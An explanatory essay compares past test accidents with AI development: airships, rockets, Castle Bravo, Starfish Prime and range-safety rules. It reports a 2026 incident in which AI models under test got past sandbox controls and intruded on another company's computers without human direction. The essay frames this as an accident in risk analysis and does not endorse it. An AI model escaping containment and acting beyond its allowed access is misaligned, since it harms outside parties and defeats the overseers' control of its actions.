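# Whether harm from development accidents stays confined to insiders and test sites

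## What it means for harm to stay at the test site

A development accident is unintended harm from a technology while people are still building, testing or evaluating it, before it enters routine use. On 28 May 2026, Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded on its launch pad at Cape Canaveral during an engine test without hurting anyone, according to Associated Press' *Blue Origin rocket explodes on the launch pad during an engine-firing test* (2026). In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and entered the computers of another company, Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

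When the public needs protection partly depends on whether accidents in AI development are more like the rocket or the intrusion. When new aircraft, rockets and reactors failed in testing, most of the dead were crews, engineers and people living nearby, and some people therefore expect an AI system under development to harm mainly those close to the project. If they are right, the developer carries most of the risk until release, and outside checks can wait until a product is about to reach customers. Others answer that AI software lacks whatever kept the earlier accidents small, because it acts over networks and anyone with the files can copy it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from the AI evaluation organisation METR, supports this second view and recommends that developers test a model for dangerous capabilities before their own staff use it widely, and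 avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle.

The claim that accidents stay local conflates who is harmed, how far the harm spreads and how severe it is. An accident can look local by one of these measures but not by another.

### What counts as a development accident

The definition doesn't settle every case, because staff sometimes run a test on a machine that has long been in routine use. Chernobyl is the best-known example. According to Princeton University Press's description of the updated edition of *Normal Accidents*, sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 study of risky industries, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown and the fire. But the reactor belonged to a working power station, so an analyst would include the disaster if classifying accidents by what the staff were doing, and exclude it if classifying them by the age of the machine. The choice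 matters a good deal because the fallout crossed national borders.

Weapons programmes raise a different difficulty, because a plant may produce plutonium around the clock for years while the bomb it supplies is still being designed. Leaks and fires at such a plant are production accidents.

Planners accept some harm in advance. If officials go ahead with a weapons test knowing that fallout will drift over a town, the harm to the town is hardly unintended. Perrow drew a similar line for industry when he excluded "run of the mill pollution" from his count of victims. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* called this a rather serious weakness, because the definition then leaves out damage that builds up in small steps. The same criticism applies to tests. If a record excludes every harm that somebody foresaw and tolerated, the harm from testing may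 look more local than it was.

In the definition, "unintended" refers to the intentions of the people running the test, so an AI system can cause an accident through steps that look purposeful. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the July intrusion as a cyberattack, which sounds deliberate, but OpenAI writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed". On that reading, the intrusion was an accident.

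### Who suffers the harm

Perrow sorted victims into four classes, according to Ohio University's *Book Review* of his study. First-party victims are the operators, whom Perrow defined broadly enough to include other workers on the site. Second-party victims are people who use the system or have business with it but do not control it, such as ship passengers or a driver delivering materials to a chemical plant. Third-party victims are bystanders, such as people on the ground where an airliner crashes. The fourth class is fetuses and future generations, whom toxic chemicals or radiation can harm long after the event.

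The order reflects how much choice people have about the risk and whether they are paid to take it. Operators have some choice and earn a wage, bystanders have little of either, and the unborn have none. Perrow also thought that as one moves down the list "the number of persons involved rises geometrically", and that the risks become less well understood.

Distance from the test matters more than consent in determining whether harm stays local, so this section rearranges the classes of people harmed. An insider works on the technology or takes part in the test, for example as an engineer, operator, test crew member or laboratory worker. A neighbour takes no part in the test but is harmed because they live or stand near the site. An outsider is harmed without having taken part or been nearby.

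| Perrow's class | Typical victims | Equivalent in a development accident |
|---|---|---|
| First party | Operators, other workers on site | Insider |
| Second party | Passengers, delivery drivers | Insider if they take part in the test, otherwise neighbour |
| Third party | Bystanders | Neighbour if near the site, otherwise outsider |
| Fourth party | Fetuses, future generations | Neighbour or outsider, depending on where the harm finds them |

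The two schemes differ in the third row. Perrow counts both a family beside the perimeter fence and a stranger on another continent as bystanders. Anyone asking whether tests endanger the wider world has to separate them, because tests could kill many neighbours without harming anyone more than a few kilometres away.

When Perrow ranked industries by how many people they could kill in a single accident, he ignored first-party victims. He put nuclear power, nuclear weapons and accidents with recombinant DNA at the top, and expected chemical plants to normally kill hundreds of bystanders rather than thousands. In December 1984, about six months after his book came out, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal in India. Perrow's later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, put the deaths at 4,000 to 10,000. The Bhopal plant was in routine use, so this was not a development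 accident, but it is a reason not to treat the worst accident so far as an upper limit.

### Reach and severity

Reach is how far harm extends from the test and how many separate people or places it affects. Severity is how bad the harm is, both for those affected and in total. The Bhopal gas leak was enormously severe but had a short reach, because the gas killed people around one plant in one city.

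Two hypothetical accidents show the difference between reach and severity. In the first, an explosion on a test stand kills 20 people, all within 500 metres. In the second, a faulty program gets into 10,000 offices in thirty countries and wastes an hour of work at each, which adds up to about five years of one person's full-time labour. The program reaches much further, but the explosion is much more severe. If one office in a thousand is a hospital ward where a patient dies because of the lost hour, the program also kills ten people, even though most offices still lose only an hour. Total harm is the number of places affected multiplied by the average harm at each, so an accident that reaches many places can do a lot of harm in total even if serious harm is rare at any one of them.

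By this measure, the New Glenn explosion reached slightly past the test site. Associated Press reported that homes shook in Cape Canaveral and Cocoa Beach, and KIRO 7's *Massive explosion of Blue Origin rocket could impact moon mission* carried the company's warning that debris might wash ashore in the following days and weeks and that nobody should touch it. The explosion did not reach much else. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket explodes during prelaunch testing at Cape Canaveral* (2026) quotes the Federal Aviation Administration as finding no impact on air traffic, and the military unit that runs the launch range said it continued to support operations at all the other launch complexes.

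The term "harm" is better confined to injury, damage and intrusion, and not extended to delays. NASA relies on New Glenn for its Moon programme, and Amazon had booked 24 launches on the rocket. If lost time counted as harm, almost any failed test of an important machine would have a national reach, and the term would lose its use. A design flaw, however, can reach beyond the test site by affecting other machines that share the design. Spaceflight Now points out that a competitor's rocket, the Vulcan, flies on the same BE-4 engine, and that a fault in the engine could affect it too.

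### What keeps an accident small

Perrow observed that hundreds of chemical plants with the potential for a disaster like Bhopal have existed for decades, but only one such disaster has occurred. He concluded that "it is very hard to have a catastrophe", because several conditions must coincide: a large volume of toxic or explosive material, the right wind or a spark, an unwarned population nearby, and a weak emergency response. The United States government calculated that 17 releases in the country over 20 years had Bhopal's catastrophic potential but lacked the other conditions. This can be read as evidence that physical limits contain most accidents, and also that some apparent limits are luck, such as the wind direction or the time of day. In 1974 an explosion devastated the Flixborough chemical plant in England and part of the nearby town, but it happened on a Saturday, when few workers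 were in and most of the townspeople were out shopping.

The most obvious limit that does not depend on luck is a finite stock of energy or material. A rocket, for example, can burn only the propellant it carries. About eight months after Bhopal, another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, had a similar accident. Less gas escaped, it was somewhat less toxic, few people were around, and hospitals treated about 100 people.

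Distance weakens most physical hazards as well. Energy that spreads evenly in all directions weakens with the square of the distance, so each square metre receives a quarter as much at twice the distance. Blast waves are even more confined. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the explosive energy, so doubling that distance takes eight times the explosive. Wind can carry gas and fallout a long way in one direction, but they also dilute as they travel.

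The third limit is that the hazard cannot copy itself, which is easy to overlook because it is true of nearly every machine. A self-spreading hazard, one that makes more of itself after release, is not limited by the amount stored at the site or the distance from it. The outcome depends on the rate of spread and hardly at all on the amount that first escaped. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round and more than a million in the twentieth. If each infects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out.

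The last factor is whether people have time to act. Perrow compares the Vaiont dam disaster in Italy, which by his figure killed 3,000 people who had no warning, with the failure of the Teton dam in the United States, where a few hours' warning meant that only a few died. The warning allowed people to get out of the water's path, and for some hazards moving people is the only possible intervention.

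| Limit | Rocket | Contagious virus | Networked program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite stock | Yes, its propellant | No, it multiplies in its hosts | Weak, it can draw power from each machine it enters |
| Weakens with distance | Yes | Partly, since carriers travel | No |
| Cannot copy itself | Yes | No | Depends on the program |
| Time to stop it | Little once it ignites, but staff can clear the pad beforehand | Often days or weeks, if anyone notices | From seconds to weeks, if anyone notices |

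The rocket can do without the last limit because it has the other three. Containing the virus and the program depends more on people detecting the problem and responding to it, and they can fail quickly. In 1988, a Cornell graduate student released a program that he meant only to gauge the size of the early internet. Within hours it copied itself to some 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recounts. Strangers at other institutions had to contain it.

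That worm was a small program built to spread. Most programs do not copy themselves, and whether an AI system under test does is a question to settle case by case.

### The AI terms

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful output. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who has the files can copy them exactly, though running the largest models takes specialised and expensive hardware. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the label moves to newer systems every few months.

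A model by itself only produces output such as text. An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser or a command line, that it uses to carry out many steps on its own. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. Through this loop, a mistake in testing can affect somebody's computer.

Developers therefore run agents under test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model apart from outside systems. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute a model's actions and restrict whether those actions can affect the outside world. For some tasks, OpenAI also turns off internet access. Like an empty stretch of coast around a rocket test, a sandbox is meant to keep harm at the test site, but it can have bugs.

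Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not the model is later released to the public. Engineers may have a model write their code for months before any customer sees it, so "before routine use" and "before release" can mean different things. Some models never reach customers. The model that mainly drove the July intrusion, for example, was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a safety check that begins at release would never have applied to it.

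When software is tested, the developer's staff are insiders, but hardly anyone is a neighbour, because living next door to a data centre does not make a person more exposed to what an agent does over the network. The harm therefore falls almost entirely on the organisation running the test or, as at Hugging Face, on outsiders.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the normal-technology view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. On this view, AI will spread much as electricity and the internet did, and people and institutions will remain in charge and control it in similar ways. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development.

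## Accident reports: tests that killed crews, engineers and people nearby

Ten fatal accidents in the development of airships, aircraft, rockets, reactors and self-driving cars killed about 204 people. About 160 were insiders, mostly crew members and engineers, 44 were neighbours such as spectators and villagers, and none were outsiders. The expectation that AI accidents will stay local rests on records like this. The physical limits of the machines explain only part of the pattern, because air show organisers and launch authorities also worked to keep the public away from tests, sometimes only after people had died.

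### Ten accidents and their dead

The table below lists ten accidents that killed someone before the design had entered routine service. Many more accidents meet both conditions, but these ten cover different machines, countries and decades, and historians know a fair amount about each. The table excludes a 1980 explosion that killed 48 people at the Plesetsk launch site in the Soviet Union, because that type of rocket had been flying for 16 years. It excludes Chernobyl because that reactor was also in routine service. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, meets both conditions, but the table omits accidents like it that reached people far outside the test area. Its empty last column therefore cannot prove that tests never kill outsiders.

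People within about ten kilometres of the launch pad, airfield or road in use count as neighbours, and those further away count as outsiders. Tolls are official where an official figure exists, with the range of other estimates in brackets.

| Accident | What happened | Insiders | Neighbours | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airship R38, Hull, 1921 | Broke up on a trial flight and fell into the Humber | 44 | 0 | 0 |
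| DH.110, Farnborough, 1952 | Prototype fighter broke up at an air show | 2 | 29 | 0 |
| R-16 missile, Baikonur, 1960 (Nedelin) | Exploded on the pad before its first flight | 78 (54 to 300) | 0 | 0 |
| SL-1, Idaho, 1961 | Prototype army reactor surged during maintenance | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Apollo 1, Florida, 1967 | Capsule caught fire in a launch rehearsal | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tu-144, Paris, 1973 | Supersonic airliner crashed on a town during an air show | 6 | 8 | 0 |
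| Long March 3B, Xichang, 1996 (Intelsat 708) | Veered off course on its first flight | 0 | 6 (up to 500) | 0 |
| VLS-1, Alcântara, 2003 | Rocket ignited on the pad during preparations | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Rocket-motor test, Mojave, 2007 | Nitrous oxide exploded on a test stand | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | Self-driving car hit a pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **160** | **44** | **0** |
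| **Share of deaths** | | **78%** | **22%** | **0%** |

The share of the dead who were insiders rather than neighbours depends largely on two disputed death tolls. Insiders would make up 20% of the dead using the lowest figure for Baikonur and the highest for Xichang, but 90% using the highest figure for Baikonur and the official toll for Xichang. The table therefore supports the claim that the dead were close to the test more strongly than the claim that most of them worked on it.

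Neighbours died only when the vehicle was moving. Five of the accidents happened on a pad, on a test stand or inside a building, and all 108 people they killed were insiders. The other five involved a moving vehicle and killed 52 insiders and 44 neighbours. R38 was the only one of those five that killed no neighbours, and it came down in a river beside a city.

The shares describe ten chosen accidents and are not a rate, which would need a denominator such as the number of tests or the number of people living near test sites. The table omits every test that killed nobody, including failures as violent as the New Glenn explosion. Choosing well-documented accidents favours large death tolls and open governments. Some accidents may still be secret, as the Soviet government kept the Baikonur explosion until 1989. Baikonur and R38 account for 60% of the deaths, so adding or dropping one large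 accident would change the shares substantially.

### Who was standing where

The death toll at Baikonur on 24 October 1960 depended heavily on how many people were on the pad. Soviet engineers were preparing the first test launch of the R-16, a 141-tonne intercontinental missile with toxic propellants that ignite on contact with each other. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who headed the programme, wanted a launch before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November, so technicians kept troubleshooting around the fully fuelled missile, and their tests began to overlap with the launch preparations. A faulty sequencer, the device that times the missile's electrical commands, fired the second-stage engine, which burst the first stage directly below it. Fire and fumes killed Nedelin and dozens of officers and engineers. Many ran for the perimeter, where a barbed-wire fence trapped them.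 A government commission found that far more people were on the pad than should have been, and most of them belonged in bunkers. Mikhail Yangel, the missile's designer, survived with burns because he had gone behind a bunker a few hundred metres away to smoke.

On 6 September 1952, a prototype of the de Havilland DH.110 jet fighter broke up during a manoeuvre at the Farnborough air show in England because of a design flaw in the leading edge of its wing. The pilot, John Derry, and the flight test observer, Anthony Richards, were killed. Wreckage fell on the crowd, killing 29 spectators and injuring 60. De Havilland modified the design, and the Royal Navy later took the aircraft into service. New British display rules required jets to stay at least 230 metres from the crowd in straight flight and 450 metres when manoeuvring. Such distances protect people inside the showground more than people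 just outside it. In 2015 a vintage jet crashed on a main road during a display at Shoreham, in southern England, killing 11 people.

The Xichang accident has the most uncertain death toll. On 15 February 1996 the Long March 3B, a Chinese rocket weighing about 426 tonnes, took off on its first flight, carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708. It veered off course almost at once, hit a hillside near the main gate of the launch centre and flattened a village. The Chinese authorities reported six dead and 57 injured, while foreign press estimates of the dead ran from a few dozen to 500. The table lists the six as neighbours, although some of them may have worked at the centre. The disputed toll makes a large difference to the accident's severity but very little to how far the harm reached, because even the highest estimate is of deaths close to the pad.

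Uber tested its self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The safety operator at the wheel was not watching the road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Of the ten accidents, this one is the closest to an accident with an AI system. The harm stayed local because the software controlled a single car, but Uber's other test cars ran the same software and had the same flaw. Uber stopped its road tests in every city after the crash.

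### Why the harm stayed close

In all ten cases, the harm was limited because each machine held a finite amount of energy and its effects weakened with distance. The danger from the R-16 was largely over once its propellant had burned, and Yangel survived because he was a few hundred metres from the heat, fumes and flying metal.

A vehicle, however, carries its fuel with it, so what matters is how far people are from where it comes down. The Tu-144 crashed with fuel aboard in Goussainville, a town about seven kilometres from the airfield. This explains why the accidents on fixed stands killed only insiders and most of the accidents with moving vehicles did not.

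None of the machines could copy itself, so one accident did not cause another. Other machines with the same flaw could still fail, as at Uber, but only if people built and deployed them. The authorities could prevent this by grounding the machines, as they did with every DH.110 after Farnborough.

People had little time to act once an accident began. The engineers at Baikonur and the spectators at Farnborough had only seconds. There was plenty of time to clear the area before each test and to change the design afterwards. How much the physical limits helped therefore depended on earlier decisions about where people would stand.

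### Keeping the public out of the way

Launch authorities now make many of those decisions by calculation, a practice called range safety that aims to keep a failing rocket from hurting the public. The American rules are in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* and the sections after it. Under the simplest strategy, physical containment, the operator shows that the rocket lacks the energy to carry any hazard beyond a marked area and clears the public from that area.

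A rocket bound for orbit has too much energy for this, so its operator normally relies on flight abort. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, defines a flight safety system as one that brings a flight to a controlled end. The system may shut down the engines or deliberately break up the rocket. Before launch, the operator sets limits on where the rocket may go and how it may behave. The system must end the flight if valid data show that the rocket has crossed a limit, or if tracking fails and the rocket could cross one undetected. The operator must allow for the delay before the system reacts and calculate the risk both if the system works and if it fails.

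The purpose of breaking up a rocket is to choose where the metal comes down, preferably over water or empty land. The amount of metal in the air stays the same.

To judge whether these measures are enough, analysts calculate how many people a launch can be expected to hurt. For each place where debris might land, they multiply three numbers:

- the probability that the rocket fails and drops debris there
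- the casualty area, meaning the total area of ground on which the debris would seriously hurt anyone present
- the population density

Adding up the results for all places gives the expected number of casualties, E_C:

E_C = Σ (Pᵢ × Aᵢ × Dᵢ)

Here P is the probability, A the casualty area and D the density for each place i. Casualties include serious injuries as well as deaths. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* gives the American threshold as level 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical ranking of injuries by severity.

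As of 13 August 2026, the rules limit the expected number of casualties among the public to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per launch, or an average of one casualty in ten thousand launches. An older version, which LegalFix reprints, set the same limit but did not count people on boats.

As an example of the calculation, a hypothetical rocket has a 10% chance of failing in flight, and its debris has a casualty area of 1,000 square metres (0.001 square kilometres). In 94% of failures the debris lands on sea that the operator has cleared, in 5% on a thinly settled coast and in 1% on a town.

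| Where debris lands | Probability | Casualty area (km²) | People per km² | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared sea | 0.094 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Coast | 0.005 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.000025 |
| Town | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| **Total** | **0.1** | | | **0.001025** |

Total expected casualties are about ten times the limit, and nearly all of them come from the town, even though only one failure in a hundred reaches it. Suppose the operator adds a flight safety system that stops 99 of every 100 rockets heading for the town while they are still over cleared sea. The probability of debris on the town and the town's share of the expected casualties both fall to 0.00001. The new total is 0.000035, about a third of the limit, although the rocket still fails one time in ten.

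An average doesn't distinguish a rare accident that hurts many people from a more likely one that hurts few. An expected value of one casualty in ten thousand flights could mean one chance in ten thousand of hurting one person, or one chance in a million of hurting a hundred. The rules therefore also require the operator to use flight abort, or demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough, if any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties in areas outside the operator's control. Without its safety system, the invented rocket would cause about 0.01 expected casualties per failure, ten times that threshold. According to *FAA Protection Criteria for FSSystems and Abort*, a paper on the change, an earlier rule had required a highly reliable safety system on every guided expendable rocket, whatever the likely consequences.

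These criteria protect the public, not the launch crew. The risk to any one member of the public must stay below one in a million per launch, while staff working on other operations at or next to the site may face ten times that risk. When a rocket test kills engineers but harms no one in the nearby town, the rules have partly worked as intended. The accident record under such rules is good evidence about tests that have exclusion zones, abort systems and risk limits, but it gives much less reassurance about tests without them, whether of rockets or of AI systems.

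In October 2026 the FAA proposed five changes to the rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026). One would let operators who rely on physical containment size the hazard area from the rocket's maximum energy, without a full analysis. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that the agency proposed three more in November, including one on when an operator may switch off the abort system during a flight. As these summaries describe them, none of the eight would change the limit of one in ten thousand.

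### Starship over the Caribbean

SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, tested these rules in 2025. It flew from Texas over busy Caribbean air routes before reaching the open Atlantic, and three of its five flights that year ended in explosions at unplanned points.

The upper stage of Starship's seventh test flight exploded on 16 January 2025, minutes after launch. Fragments spread over an area nearly the size of New Jersey, according to FAA documents that ProPublica obtained. Some landed on beaches and roads in the Turks and Caicos Islands, roughly 2,600 kilometres from the pad, and damaged an outsider's car. The FAA found that nobody was hurt, according to FOX 4's *FAA closes investigation of January SpaceX Starship explosion*. This accident reached much further than the ten in the table but did almost no harm.

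Airliners were in greater danger than people on the ground. The FAA activated a debris response area, a zone it closes when wreckage may fall outside the airspace already closed for the launch. At least 11 aircraft were inside the zone when Starship exploded, and they took up to 15 minutes to leave. Dozens of flights diverted or changed course, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *SpaceX's Starship explodes mid-flight, airlines diverted* (2025). Others circled outside the zone, and several asked to divert because they were low on fuel, the FAA said in a statement carried by Michigan Public (2025). An Iberia flight carrying 283 people could not wait and crossed the closed zone to land in Puerto Rico. FAA documents described an "extreme safety risk" to three aircraft carrying about 450 people, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo.

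The diversions and delays show how close the accident came to causing harm, though they are not harm in the sense used here. Aaron Boley of the University of British Columbia, who studies the danger that falling space objects pose to aircraft, told ProPublica that 300 grams of debris could destroy an aircraft. A single collision could have killed more outsiders than the total number of people who died in the ten accidents in the table.

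The limit of one in ten thousand does not count people in aircraft. To protect them, the operator must set hazard areas large enough to keep the chance of a dangerous fragment hitting an aircraft below one in a million. This requires predicting where debris will fall and how long it will take to land. After the January explosion, the FAA kept the zone closed for about 86 minutes, but a SpaceX executive later said that the debris had taken "hours" to reach the ground. Kelvin Coleman, who ran the FAA's commercial space office at the time, said the risk had stayed within the agency's limits. ProPublica reported in a follow-up article that neither SpaceX nor the FAA has released data on where the debris fell, so independent researchers cannot easily check his claim.

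Starship's eighth flight broke up on 6 March 2025. Pilots had received a warning beforehand about where debris might fall, but at least five aircraft were still inside the danger zones, and they left within minutes. The FAA counted 171 delayed departures, 28 diverted flights and 40 flights held in the air, according to NDTV's *240 Flights Disrupted By Explosion Of Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship*. Debris fell in the Bahamas, and the agency reported no injuries or serious damage.

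For the ninth flight, on 27 May, the FAA closed airspace in advance along a path extending 1,600 nautical miles (almost 3,000 kilometres) from the launch site. It also required a launch outside the busiest hours. The booster exploded over the Gulf of Mexico and the upper stage over the Indian Ocean, but this time the FAA diverted only one aircraft and held one other. It reported that no debris fell outside the closed area, although pieces of the booster later washed up on Mexican beaches. The FAA had forecast that the closure would disrupt at least 175 flights.

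Three break-ups without an injury are weak evidence that the launches met the limit for people on the ground. If the expected number of casualties had been 0.01 per launch, a hundred times the limit, there would still have been about a 97% chance of no casualties in three launches. The FAA became more cautious about aircraft, and in January 2026 it issued its first safety alert to pilots about launch debris. The alert warned that debris can also fall where the agency has not closed the airspace, such as over oceans without radar coverage.

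The failures found in 2026 ended in the sea. enikos.gr's *Βίντεο* (2026) reports that in May an upper stage came down in the Indian Ocean as planned and then exploded. In September another broke apart when it hit the ocean, according to Politis' *Ιστορική επιτυχία με απρόοπτο για τη SpaceX*. According to SpaceX's account in Rediff's *SpaceX makes history, catches Starship returning from orbit* (2026), the booster of the fifteenth flight was due back at its launch tower on 13 November, but an automated abort sent it to a point offshore, where its flight termination system activated. Neither Rediff nor WSVN's *SpaceX’s Starship soars into orbit after booster explosion* mentions any injury.

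The upper stage of that flight returned safely to the Texas tower the next day. Its planned route crossed thinly populated parts of northern Mexico and southern Texas, making this Starship's first re-entry over inhabited land, according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX sends Starship into orbit but diverts its booster*. SpaceX also plans to launch from Florida within months. To keep the expected number of casualties the same on routes over more people, the rocket must fail less often or its debris must threaten a smaller area.

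## Accident reports: tests whose harm travelled beyond the site

A launch operator can protect strangers from debris only by correctly predicting where it might fall. The harm from tests at Bikini Atoll in 1954, above Johnston Island in 1962 and at Chernobyl in 1986 went far beyond what the people running them had forecast. Anthrax that leaked from a weapons plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 also travelled a long way, but that leak did not come from a test. Castle Bravo, the Bikini explosion, alone disproves the claim that development accidents never hurt outsiders. It is the only one of the four that both injured people far away and clearly meets the definition of a development accident, so these cases are little evidence of how often such accidents hurt outsiders.

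### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated Castle Bravo, an experimental hydrogen bomb, on a reef at Bikini in the Marshall Islands. An earlier device, Ivy Mike, had needed refrigeration and filled a three-storey building. Bravo used a dry fuel, lithium deuteride, that could go into a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15 (one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives a slightly lower prediction of 5 to 6 megatons.

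The designers had left out a nuclear reaction. About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which splits when a neutron hits it and produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. Nearly all the rest was lithium-7, and the designers expected it to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 too:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This reaction produces tritium and releases a neutron that can split more lithium. The extra tritium fused and gave off fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel. Splitting uranium creates most of the radioactive material in fallout, so the omitted reaction increased the bomb's fallout as well as its explosive power.

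Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that fallout would have reached inhabited islands even at the predicted yield, although the yield error is the best-known explanation of what followed. They blame the planners' assumption that most of Bravo's debris would enter the stratosphere and lose most of its radioactivity before it came down. The stratosphere is a calm layer of air that begins about 18 kilometres above the tropics, and fine dust can stay in it for months. Ivy Mike had seemed to confirm the assumption in 1952, because scientists could account for only about 5% of its debris afterwards.

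The planners therefore treated the source of the fallout as a column 24 kilometres wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere. The real cloud rose past that level and spread about 160 kilometres wide. It carried some ten million tons of pulverised coral, including grains up to half a millimetre across, which fell out within hours.

The forecast included safety margins. The planners counted 12 hours of dangerous fallout instead of the six expected from experience, and they widened the danger sector by 15 degrees on each side instead of the usual 10. These margins covered errors in quantities the planners had already considered, but they did not help when the source of the fallout was several times wider than the model allowed.

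Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted. Kunkle and Ristvet reject this because the forecast was only about 10 degrees off at the heights that mattered, which was within normal error. They also found that Los Alamos had calculated an upper limit of 15 megatons before the test and told the scientists in charge. Their best evidence that the yield was not decisive is a later test, Castle Union, which released 7 megatons. Its cloud still rose to 29 kilometres and was 72 kilometres wide after ten minutes, compared with 35 and 120 kilometres for Bravo.

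This shows that a smaller Bravo would probably have dropped fallout on the same islands, although the islanders may have received a lower dose because a smaller explosion would have made less radioactive material. Kunkle and Ristvet accept that the high yield made matters worse. They worked for Los Alamos and the defence agency, so they had some institutional interest in whether the planners looked careless.

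Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was landing on the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, about 180 kilometres from the explosion. The people of Rongelap were on an island further south, and early estimates put their dose at about 1.75 grays. That was enough to cause vomiting, skin burns and hair loss, but less than half the dose that kills about half of untreated adults. The US Navy evacuated them two days after the explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation. Utirik, the most distant atoll the Navy evacuated, is nearly 500 kilometres from Bikini.

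The *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23, was fishing well over 100 kilometres east of Bikini, outside the zone the Americans had told ships to avoid. White ash fell on the deck for hours, and the whole crew developed radiation sickness. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died on 23 September 1954. American officials blamed hepatitis, which he may have caught from the blood transfusions he needed because of the radiation.

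The islanders' most serious illnesses came years later. Doctors found the first thyroid nodule among the Rongelap people in 1963, and most of those who had been under ten at the time of the test eventually developed thyroid abnormalities. Lekoj Anjain, who was one year old in 1954, died of leukaemia in 1972. In 2010 researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from all the American tests in the Marshall Islands would cause about 170 cancers over the lifetimes of the roughly 25,000 people who lived there during the testing. Among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and the neighbouring atoll of Ailinginae, they attributed 55% of all cancers to the fallout.

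The islanders and the fishermen were outsiders by the ten-kilometre rule used for the ten fatal accidents. If Kuboyama's death were added to the 204 in that count, outsiders would make up about 0.5% of the dead. The share is small partly because the count covers only people who died at once or within months. That method suits explosions and crashes, but radiation can take decades to kill, and by then doctors usually cannot tell which cancers it caused.

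Officials made several choices that may have increased the islanders' exposure to fallout. They decided not to evacuate the nearby atolls, partly to save money. They rejected dropping the bomb from an aircraft, which would have greatly reduced the fallout, because a drop could not be accurate enough for their measurements. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the winds were somewhat better on 27 and 28 February and the device was ready, but the commander had orders not to fire before 1 March. The Rongelap people went home in 1957, after delays that documents in the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* attribute to unsafe conditions. They left again in 1985 because they feared the remaining contamination.

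### Starfish Prime

In the Starfish Prime test on 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific to study what a nuclear explosion does in space. At that height there is almost no air to carry a blast wave or absorb radiation, and the test produced no immediate fallout. Its effects spread through an electromagnetic pulse and through electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field.

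Gamma rays from the bomb knocked electrons out of air molecules in the upper atmosphere. The electrons gave off an intense burst of radio waves as Earth's magnetic field bent their paths. The burst induced a surge of current in long conductors on the ground, such as power lines. Scientists had predicted the pulse, but it was far stronger than they expected, according to Discover's *The 50th Anniversary of Starfish Prime*.

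The surge put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. *Discover* describes hundreds of failed lights and widespread telephone outages. In *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (1976), a review for Los Alamos, the physicist Herman Hoerlin mentions only brief outages in one street lighting system on Oahu and faults in some electronic equipment. On either account, the damage was minor but occurred very far from the test.

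The satellites fared worse. Radioactive debris from the bomb gave off fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet. Hoerlin attributes the belt to a small part of the debris that shot up to 1,000 or 2,000 kilometres or more, where the electrons could circulate for a long time. American scientists knew that a belt could form, because three much smaller explosions in 1958, the Argus tests, had created artificial belts. But in National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space*, David Sibeck of NASA recalls surprise at how strong the Starfish belt was, how long it lasted and how much it damaged satellites.

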